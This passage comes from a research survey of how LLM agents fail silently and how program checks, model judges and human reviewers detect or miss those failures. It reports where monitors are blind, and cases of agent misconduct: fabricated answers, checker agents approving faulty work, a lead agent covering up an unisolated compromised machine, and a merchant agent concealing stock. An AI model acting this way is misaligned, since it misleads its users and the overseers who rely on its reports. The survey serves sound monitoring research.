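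The programs themselves had bugs. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with those of a language-model judge. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of these. For example, the checker for the photo editor darktable looked for image tags in the wrong database and reported that they were missing. An automated process repaired 68 of the 76 faults. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on 85% of the 120 test runs, compared with 79% for the judge. After the repairs, the programs agreed with people on 94%. So most of their lead over the judge came from debugging that relied on a judge. Comparing verdicts can't reveal a fault when the judge makes the same mistake as the program.

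The task selection also favoured the programs, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program could check fully. They excluded 17 that needed visual judgment, such as judging whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. Both misses and false alarms lower agreement, so the agreement figure doesn't give a miss rate.

### Cheap checks on the transcript

A monitor often has only the transcript and can't open the application, but a program can still compare the agent's claims with what the tools returned. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested this on small models, including Qwen2.5 7B, that gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One check recomputes the total from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires.

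On the first 120 runs, recomputing the total caught 60% of failures, and adding the check on required calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. Dubey had designed the checks after studying failures in those runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a better test. On that set, recomputing the total caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 correct runs. A statistical monitor that learns what normal runs look like caught 54% of failures in the first set, with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

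These results are good, but a monitor that raised no false alarms in 127 correct runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, if only 2% of runs fail silently, about half of all alarms would be false. The high recall also depends on having a list of required calls, which is easy to write for a fixed procedure but hard for an open-ended task.

A third check tests whether each tool's reply has a form the tool can produce. It raised no false alarms in 1,825 correct runs and caught 46% of planted data corruptions, nearly always within one step.

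Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. It flagged all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted towards a different goal, but only 18% of the runs with corrupted data. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted runs in the same set. Monitors that rely on different signals can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. This was harder to achieve by combining several language models.

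Dubey tested whether agents could correct flagged runs by returning each run to the last step at which the agent had gathered information and letting it continue from there. Retrying without a hint corrected 16% of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it any numbers, corrected 45% and raised the overall share of successful runs from 52% to 73%. Giving the agent the values that the check had found did no better, at 36%, even though these hints contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. The repairs didn't break any correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any.

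### Why truncated data gets past the checks

Dubey's check on totals assumes the tools returned complete data. Kaynar and colleagues tested a similar monitor while deliberately making tools fail. Four agents, built on two Llama models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. The nine kinds of fault included refused permissions, locked databases, timeouts and incomplete replies.

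Without a monitor, the agents gave a correct answer in 45.6% of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, failed honestly in 37.1%, and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. Kaynar and colleagues call all the wrong or unsupported answers fabrications, even when the agent hadn't detected a problem.

An early version of their monitor simply asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answers, so Kaynar and colleagues replaced this question with checks that a program could mostly carry out:

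1. A program extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tools' output. It rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value that the program can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For a sum, an average or a count, a program recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the first check can reject anything, so that a correct total passes even if no tool had returned it.
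4. A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

If an answer fails, the monitor sends it back with an instruction, and the agent can revise it once. A correct answer is therefore not necessarily lost when the monitor wrongly rejects it. The monitor also supervises the run. Once an error has appeared, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews each later step and can advise the agent.

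With the full monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabrications fell to 10.8%. Fabrications fell for all four agents, but Claude Haiku's correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Some of the gain in correct answers may come from Sonnet's advice, since Sonnet is a stronger model than any of the agents. When Kaynar and colleagues only told the agents to report missing data and not to invent values, fabrications still fell to 13.7%, but correct answers didn't increase.

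The monitor helped least with incomplete replies, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With 324 runs in each condition, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Without the fourth check, the rate was 40.7%, slightly higher than with no monitor. The instruction to be honest didn't help here either, because an agent can't report that data is missing if it hasn't noticed.

The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 had received only half of the rows and added them correctly. No error had appeared, so Sonnet had no reason to intervene. Sonnet never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete replies. A program that recalculates the total from the same rows at the end also gets $32,000, so the answer passes. The information limit applies to programs as much as to language models, so neither can detect the mistake from the transcript without new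 evidence, such as a row count.

The 38.3% probably understates the danger of truncated data, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault was triggered, truncation changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row.

### Tool calls that are valid but wrong

A tool can also return a complete and accurate reply to the wrong request. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created this failure with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. After an agent wrote its first tool call, Gurram replaced one detail in it with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent could discover the change only from the tool's reply.

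Across 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the change raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. Of the tasks that agents completed correctly without the change, 55% went wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the call with the right value. Error rates were high even without the change, partly because Gurram's test software accepted final answers that agents wrote before their tool calls ran.

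The monitor in this study was a program that withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. Its error rule fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with a changed value and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one, so it didn't detect the change, because the altered calls were valid and ran normally. The number rule wouldn't catch this failure either, because the tool did return Manchester's temperature. A more promising check would compare each call with the user's request and detect that the city is different. Gurram tried this on recorded runs and got a good result, but considers it only a suggestion for further work because it followed partly from how the test was built.

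The monitor also did poorly on ordinary failures. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it withheld answers on 186 of 475 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had picked tasks at random. Some of this shortfall is variation between runs, but the monitor reduced wrong answers mainly by reducing how often the agent answered. Earlier versions of the paper credited the monitor with reducing hallucinations, but Gurram withdrew that claim after scoring the runs against the correct tool results. Before trusting a monitor, an operator should therefore check that it catches more failures than random alarms raised at the same rate.

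### Judges with and without the transcript

Gurram's experiment also shows that a judge may detect little without the transcript. A panel of three language models received each final answer and a reference text that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so a plausible temperature for the wrong city would look much like a correct answer. On the same 1,085 pairs, the panel's estimate of the error rate rose from 67.2% to 69.7% when Gurram changed a value. The rise was 2.5 points instead of 22, and chance could explain it.

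People had the same difficulty. Three annotators judged 100 answers using similar references and agreed closely with each other, but in 18 cases their majority verdict differed from that of a program that compared each run with the correct tool results. Gurram checked these cases against the tools' actual output, which supported the program in 16 and was ambiguous in the other two. The annotators' agreement was not evidence that they were right, because they all lacked the same information.

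The panel lacked both the transcript and the correct answer, so this test doesn't isolate the transcript's value. A better experiment would have one judge assess the same answers with and without the transcript, and change nothing else.

A monitor with access to the transcript can still reach an unsound verdict. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) present a language for writing rules about an agent's tool calls so that a program can check them. One rule requires every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in something a tool returned. They compared this rule with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that was given the whole transcript and decided whether the transcript supported every claim in the answer. The comparison covered 1,917 runs in which three agents answered 160 questions about where functions and classes were defined in public code.

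The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of runs, but mostly because both rejected the large majority of answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The rule accepted 20.9% of answers and the judge 6.4%. If the 77.6% agreement is right, both accepted only about 2.5% of answers, so the rule rejected roughly three-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge applied the same requirement as the rule and added further ones. Without an independent check, it isn't possible to tell which was right more often.

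An answer can also be correct without support from the transcript, or wrong despite having it. The smallest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gave few correct answers, and the rule would have flagged 69% of them, compared with 46% of its wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers that passed were refusals, which contain nothing to check and count as honest failures here. The agent seems to have produced the flagged correct answers from memory, without finding them in the code. The two larger agents did this even more often. With the ordinary prompt, about half of their answers were correct, and the rule would have flagged nearly every run.

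Rules about procedure have the same limitation. In another test, Elkoussy and Perez measured how closely agents followed a prescribed sequence of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.74 for compliance and gave the right answer 94% of the time, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 and was right only 43% of the time. Such rules are useful when the procedure itself matters, as with a required check for dangerous drug combinations, but they are a poor substitute for checking the result.

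### What the checks cost and what they cannot detect

Running a check takes anywhere from microseconds of computing to dozens of model calls. The checks that need the least computing tend to require more preparation or detect fewer kinds of failure.

| Monitor | Running cost | What the operator must supply | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | About 65 model calls for a run with 47 screenshots | The task and all the screenshots | An error that never appears on screen |
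| Wei and colleagues' programs | No model calls | A checker for each application and criteria for each task | A fault in the visual layout |
| Dubey's checks | No model calls, and about one per run for repair | A list of required calls | A wrong but plausible value from a tool |
| Kaynar and colleagues' monitor | 6.4 model calls per run on average, and at most one more at the end | A model stronger than the agent | Truncated data |
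| Gurram's monitor | 7 microseconds | Access to the transcript | A valid call with the wrong details |
| Elkoussy and Perez's rules | No model calls | Rules written by an expert | A wrong answer that follows the rules |

The Universal Verifier consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of instructions to its models. An AI agent writing the instructions from scratch reached about 70% of the human designer's result in 5% of the time.

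None of these monitors can make up for a specification that misstates what a correct result is. Rosset and colleagues found that their model invented requirements. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the criteria also required ticket information and web links, which nobody had asked for, and so failed a run that had done the task. Criteria can also let failures through by testing the wrong thing. If a user asks how many people work remotely and the agent counts advertisements for remote jobs instead, it will satisfy a criterion that makes the same substitution.

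Specifications written by people or simple programs can also be wrong. Gurram found that the stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, or 38%. A script had produced many of these lists by drawing new random details instead of reusing the ones in the request. Scoring the agents against these lists would have lowered their measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. A monitor that relied on a contradictory list would have raised a false alarm whenever an agent did what the user asked.

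A corrupted source is harder to deal with, because every check that relies on it is corrupted too. Dubey notes that a program can't recognise a wrong number in the right format without an outside reference. Repair doesn't help here, since a second request to a broken tool returns the same bad result.

Even the count query from the sales example would miss the problem if half of the sales had never reached the database. The agent would receive 500 records, the query would also return 500, and the recalculated total would match the report. To catch this, the monitor would need evidence from outside the database, such as the company's bank deposits for the quarter.

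## Records of agent teams and deployed systems

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, people who run agents for real work have no set of correct answers to check the results against. But their records, and large collections of agents' runs, contain failures that nobody planted, including some that arise only when several agents work together.

### Teams that check their own work

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs by teams of agents working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams ran on seven frameworks, software packages that give each agent a role and pass messages between agents. In one, ChatDev, the agents play the staff of a software company. The seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

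Six experts read about 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme Cemri and colleagues call MAST. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a comparison with the experts, o1 found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of its labels were right, so the shares below are approximate.

| Kind of failure | Share | Most common types |
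|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misunderstanding between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking when something is unclear (6.8%) |
| Weak verification | 24% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

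The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the labelled failures, not of runs. Some of the grouping is debatable. Stopping too early is counted as weak verification, but an agent can do it without anyone checking badly. Without that type, weak verification accounts for 17% of the failures. Acting against its own reasoning is counted as misunderstanding between agents, though an agent that works alone can do it too. Without that type, the share for misunderstanding between agents falls to 19%.

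Many of the teams included an agent to check the others' work. These checkers often did only superficial tests, such as whether a program compiled, even when their instructions asked for thorough ones. A chess program from ChatDev was unusable but passed its reviews, which had not tested it against the rules of chess. Systems with explicit checkers still tended to have fewer failures. When Cemri and colleagues added a step to ChatDev that compared the program with the task's overall goal, success on one set of programming tasks improved by 15.6%.

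These systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Weak checking remains a problem with newer models, however. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running three of them. In most failed runs, an agent wrongly approved a faulty result, and this separated failed runs from successful ones more than any other type of failure. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since an agent can approve a faulty result only if there is one.

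Agents can also exchange the right information but fail to combine it into a correct answer. This happened often in Silo-Bench, a study that ran 1,620 experiments on problems whose data the researchers had divided among several agents (summarised in Meiklejohn, 2026, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*). A monitor that reads all the messages in such a run has the evidence it needs, but it has to combine that evidence itself.

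### Agents that hold different information

MAST covers teams that work for one employer, but agents increasingly deal with agents that work for someone else, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies more than 2,500 runs of this kind in 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. The agents used recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own isolated computer environment with private documents and passwords, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers could therefore compare what an agent claimed with what its environment had recorded.

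Shekkizhar and colleagues used automatic tagging to mark events such as contacting another agent or filing a report before a reply had arrived. They then grouped recurring behaviours into 20 types of failure and checked the most important tags against the logs. The types cover finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and conduct. They claim only that these failures occur, and give no rate for each type. They also mostly tested each model with its own developer's software, so their data can't separate the effects of the model from those of the software.

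Some of these failures would be hard to notice from the final document. One legal agent listed an expert report and a sales file as "not provided". Two other agents in its directory held them, but it had contacted none of its three colleagues. Its memorandum scored 0.75 out of 1. A monitor that read only the memorandum would see an apparently honest statement of its limits. In the negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements missed gains that the two sides could have shared. Both sides had filed matching contracts, so a consistency check would have passed all 73.

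Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. In one task, an agent that could reach the internet concluded that it couldn't, because one of its tools had refused a request. A false report like this can lead a whole team to give up. The paper's summary states more broadly that no agent verifies another's claim on its own initiative, but some agents in the transcripts compared a claim with records they already had and objected.

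### Noticing a problem and acting on it

One of the 20 types is "detection without consequence", in which an agent sees a contradiction and carries on as if it hadn't. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent's records showed that attackers had used a machine called vpn-gw-2. The lead agent, which had private instructions to cover this up, reported that it had isolated vpn-gw-1. The analyst pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to isolate vpn-gw-2, but it refused. In its final record, the analyst described the conflict in the text but entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated machine. That entry was arguably accurate, since the lead claimed to have isolated vpn-gw-1. But someone who read only that field would have no reason to think that vpn-gw-2 was still connected.

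In another case, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents. The merchant's agent replied that only two were left and the rest depended on a restock in 18 days. The shopper's agent pointed out that this conflicted with a public shipping schedule. The merchant had 40 tents but refused to reveal its stock. The shopper's agent accepted the explanation and recorded that no purchase was possible.

A monitor can also notice a failure without preventing it. A judge may mention a discrepancy in its reasoning and still pass the run, so an operator should score its final verdict. Even a correct alarm prevents nothing unless a person or system acts on it. In one software-release scenario, an agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the warning could not stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped the package anyway. If a monitor catches 80% of failures and people act on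 60% of its correct alarms, the system stops only 48% of failures.

### Competent agents that fail together

Agents can also fail as a group when none of them is dishonest or incompetent. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had agents schedule meetings for a professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. Each agent could see only the calendar of the person it represented. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved every task. In one set-up, all the agents ran GPT-5.4, and in the other, one agent, usually the professor's, ran Claude Opus 4.8.

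The hardest task was to find one time for a group meeting. When the agents wrote to each other separately and kept a separate memory for each conversation, the GPT-5.4 teams succeeded in 50% of runs with one assistant and 20% with seven. With Opus as the professor's agent, the rate was 70% with one assistant and 0% with three or more. Opus usually began by asking everyone when they were free, but it couldn't combine the answers because each conversation started without knowledge of the others. When each agent had one memory for all its conversations, the Opus team's success rate with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. Chugh and colleagues ran each setting only ten times, so chance may explain smaller differences, but the rise from 0% to 90% is too large for chance to explain.

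Some failed runs never reached an agreement, which is easy to notice. Others ended in split bookings, where assistants had different times for the same meeting. As in Heng's examples, a monitor that reads the conversations one at a time may pass them all, because each can end with a confirmed booking. A program that compares the calendars would find the mismatch. It would also catch another error in these experiments, in which a student's agent mistook an existing meeting with an adviser for the new one and changed it.

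Transcript length was again a poor sign of failure. With one professor and one student, the GPT-5.4 agents booked the meeting in all ten runs but sent an average of 162 messages, when a few would have been enough. After the booking, they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks.

Chugh and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent passes on false information. Agents told that an existing commitment was cancelled often changed their calendars without checking, and some did so after recognising that nobody had verified the cancellation. Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", a layer of software that would enforce rules such as who may speak next, how many participants must agree, and who has the authority to cancel a meeting, but they haven't yet tested whether it works.

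### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's record of a running assistant is closer to what an operator faces, because nobody staged its failures. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and writing daily digests, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. By June it had 4,286 unit tests (small programs that check parts of the code) and 827 other automatic checks. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents, nearly three a week, in which something failed while all the automatic indicators looked normal.

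| How the failure stayed hidden | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A safety script relied on a command that Macs don't have, so it reported every tool as unavailable |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software hid the error or its cause | 5 | A digest failed two days in a row, and the alert left out the reason, an exhausted usage quota |
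| The system turned an error or stray information into plausible text | 4 | A model reported an industry crisis that didn't exist |
| A step never happened, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in a collected web page. Every night, a job asked a language model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes. The character interrupted the program as it wrote a request, so the server received an incomplete message and replied with an error. A logging function wrote the error to the same output stream as the results, and the system saved it as a point of interest. Another model, asked to find themes across all the points, found a series of error messages among them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent this to its owner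 as a routine digest, and no alarm went off. The most important repair was a single instruction that sent error messages to a separate stream.

A monitor that read only the digest would have had to know, or look up, that there was no crisis. The saved points were much clearer evidence, because they contained error messages instead of facts. Better writing doesn't help with this kind of failure, because it makes the result more convincing.

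Wu reports that the failures went undiscovered for between 13 hours and 60 days, although one of the incidents was a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file that happened to control the assistant's behaviour. The assistant then answered every message with a code word that the messaging software removed, so its owner received nothing. In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system had denied the backup program access to an external disk. The tools that Wu used to investigate were also denied access, and they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A monitor with its own tools could make the same mistake if it can't tell an empty database from one it isn't allowed to read.

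### Who found the failures

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, typically after noticing that a digest seemed shallow or an expected message hadn't arrived. Wu also set aside half an hour each week to read the output as a user would. The 70% is a rough estimate and may reflect an unusually attentive owner. It also covers failures found over days or weeks of use, so it doesn't measure how well people detect failures when they review individual runs. Measuring that would take controlled tests.

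Wu also reports that the automatic audit rules prevented none of the first 15 incidents, and that 12 of these involved something no rule covered. By the operators' own assessment, the rules added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again, but this count includes incidents that the new rules would block only in part.

The figure of zero is weaker evidence against the audit than it seems, because Wu included an incident only if it had gone unnoticed while the automatic indicators looked normal. A failure that the audit caught in time wouldn't be among the 22. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, which found almost none of the incidents, but it also applies to the audit. The record shows that thousands of checks left serious gaps, but not what share of all failures they caught.

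The checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of them reported a pass without checking anything, because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field, which was empty. Wu discovered this when a new check passed a violation that Wu had deliberately introduced to test it. An operator can test a monitor the same way before relying on it.

Most of these defences were tests and fixed rules, so the record gives little evidence of how well a language model would have done. The closest thing to a monitor was a model that Wu added during the study to criticise the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication, but it also had two bugs, one of which made it report that a text was cut off when it wasn't. Wu doesn't measure how many failures it missed.

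The study also covers only one system. The people who ran that system classified the incidents, with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the paper. The study leaves out failures that were still undiscovered when it ended. Those failures stayed hidden longest, so 60 days isn't an upper limit on how long a failure can go unnoticed.

### Monitors inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to publish information about the monitors they use on their own agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to review its internal coding agents after each session. The monitor reads the agents' actions and internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. Over five months, it covered tens of millions of runs and raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at moderate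 severity, or fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs.

These figures concern misconduct, meaning actions that go against the user's intentions or the company's security rules. An honest mistake often involves no such action. A misconduct monitor could correctly pass the run in the sales example, even though the total is wrong. So an operator can infer almost nothing from a low number of alerts about how often the agents' work is correct.

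Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the main problem OpenAI saw was agents trying too hard to complete a task. An agent trying that hard might also claim a success it hadn't achieved, but the published alerts don't measure this. Tarre also reports that a test exercise was easier for the monitor than real deployments were, which is a reason to expect lower recall in practice than in tests.

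METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined the same kind of risk from outside. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the agents they use internally. The main concern was a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also covers a test of Anthropic's monitors for severe misbehaviour.

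### Why these records can't give a monitor's recall

Field records can show that a kind of failure happens, how long it lasted and who found it. They are less useful for estimating how often agents fail. MAST's percentages show how failures divide among types, and Wu counts incidents, each of which may have affected many runs, so neither gives a base rate. An operator's records also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

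Recall has the same problem. It appears higher when people discover fewer of the failures the monitor missed. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs and 200 silent failures, the monitor caught 160 and missed 40. Suppose customers later report 10 of the missed ones. The company then knows of 170 failures, so the monitor's recall appears to be 94% (160 of 170) when it is really 80% (160 of 200).

OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, according to IT Brief UK. This is better evidence than a count of alerts, because the employees' reports didn't depend on the monitor. But employees can report only what they notice, and those cases may be the easiest for a monitor to detect. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of reports, because a monitor with 75% recall would have about a 24% chance of catching five out of five cases, but only a 6%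 chance of catching ten out of ten.

To estimate recall properly, the operator has to check a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed, using evidence that shows whether each result is right. In the example, the monitor passed 8,860 runs, so a sample of 1,000 would contain four or five of the 40 missed failures. If the operator finds five, the best estimate is that the monitor missed 44 failures and has a recall of 78%. But with so few failures in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

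## Experiments and field studies on human reviewers

A random sample of passed runs reveals a monitor's misses only if reviewers can recognise a failure. A person found about 70% of the incidents in Wu's assistant, but over days or weeks of use. Experiments with planted errors give a better idea of how much people miss when they review one result at a time.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

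In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each supervised an AI agent on six short programming tasks. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. On two tasks the code was correct. On two others it had a silent defect, which passed the task's automatic checks. On the remaining two it had a visible defect, which failed the checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

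Participants noticed the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks and repaired it in 28 (39%). They readily identified the visible defects, which they could hardly have overlooked because they were not supposed to hand in a task until its checks passed. Dissanayake and colleagues give no repair rate for the visible defects.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether a defect remained. On the silent-defect tasks, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4.1 out of 5 on average. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they gave a 4 or a 5. Participants who had repaired the defect were only about 0.2 to 0.3 points more confident than those who hadn't.

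Most participants did check the agent's work, but many of their checks couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the code had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The 43 unrepaired defects break down as follows:

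| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't repair it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, then, the participant never produced a result that would have revealed the problem. The faulty line was in the code on the screen, but finding it required careful reading.

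Participants who repaired the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.9 points more thorough on the one they repaired.

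The share of silent defects repaired rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The repair rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. In between, participants saw how their first solutions had done, and one said this made them suspect a trap. Participants didn't check more often afterwards, but more of their checks tested the right thing. Reviewers at work are seldom told about the failures they missed.

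A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak.

The 39% detection rate is specific to this experiment. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, and the tasks were short exercises with little at stake. People might check more carefully when a mistake would cost money. But two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and someone who reviews agents that fail silently in 2% of runs has much less reason to stay suspicious.

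### A clearer display made people faster and more confident

If people overlook the important evidence, a better display of the agent's work might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, which lets a person supervise an agent operating a web browser.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again, but 10 of 12 attempts to work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent was supposed to put a pizza in a shopping cart. One participant added two side dishes, read in the log that the cart held three items, and believed it, although the browser showed only two.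 A monitor makes the same mistake when it relies on the transcript over the state of the shop.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements. They found the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, so a display that emphasises the process can encourage misplaced trust.

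Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects in standard deviations, which compare a change with the ordinary variation in the data. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, too little to distinguish from no change. When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 higher than with the old display. The study had 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, reviewers may tell an operator that a new display helps a lot even if they miss just as many errors with it.

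### How experienced developers review agents' work

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying how they check work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about what they do at work. Nearly all used coding agents several times a week, and 12 worked for the same large technology company.

Much of their oversight came before the agent started. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Most of the checking came at the end, when they reviewed the result, and they described four shortcuts for doing this faster:

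- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

One developer also gave the same task to two agents and was more confident if their answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

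The developers had practical reasons for these shortcuts. Code written by someone else takes longer to understand, agents produce a lot of it, and every correction can change other parts of the program, forcing the reviewer to start again. Some developers were stricter when an error would matter more. One read and approved every line of code that went into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

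Interviews can't measure how many failures these shortcuts let through. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, when the developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks would make a full review harder and the shortcuts more tempting.

### Which errors people catch and which agents catch

People and agents might still help each other if they notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three experiments at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of agents that mapped how nanoparticles were arranged in thin films. A lead agent assigned the work to specialist agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the measurements, chose where to measure next and plotted the results.

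Afterwards, a model went through all the messages and identified 392 corrections. For each one, it recorded who had introduced the error, who had caught it and who had fixed it. The specialist agents' errors came to light in these ways:

| Who caught the specialist agents' errors | Experiment 1 (24 errors) | Experiment 2 (64 errors) | Experiment 3 (57 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 12% | 12% | 26% |
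| The lead agent | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| The agent that made the error | 33% | 22% | 30% |
| Another specialist agent | 4% | 17% | 4% |

The scientist's share is small, but the scientist also wrote less than 1% of the text in the messages. To catch a failure, the scientist often had to look at the results and use some knowledge of physics. In one case, the software was supposed to allow measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent had confirmed this setting, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, which meant the setting had never taken effect. The scientist also noticed that the system had drifted towards measuring the wrong crystal structure, and that some fitted orientations were not based on any real signal.

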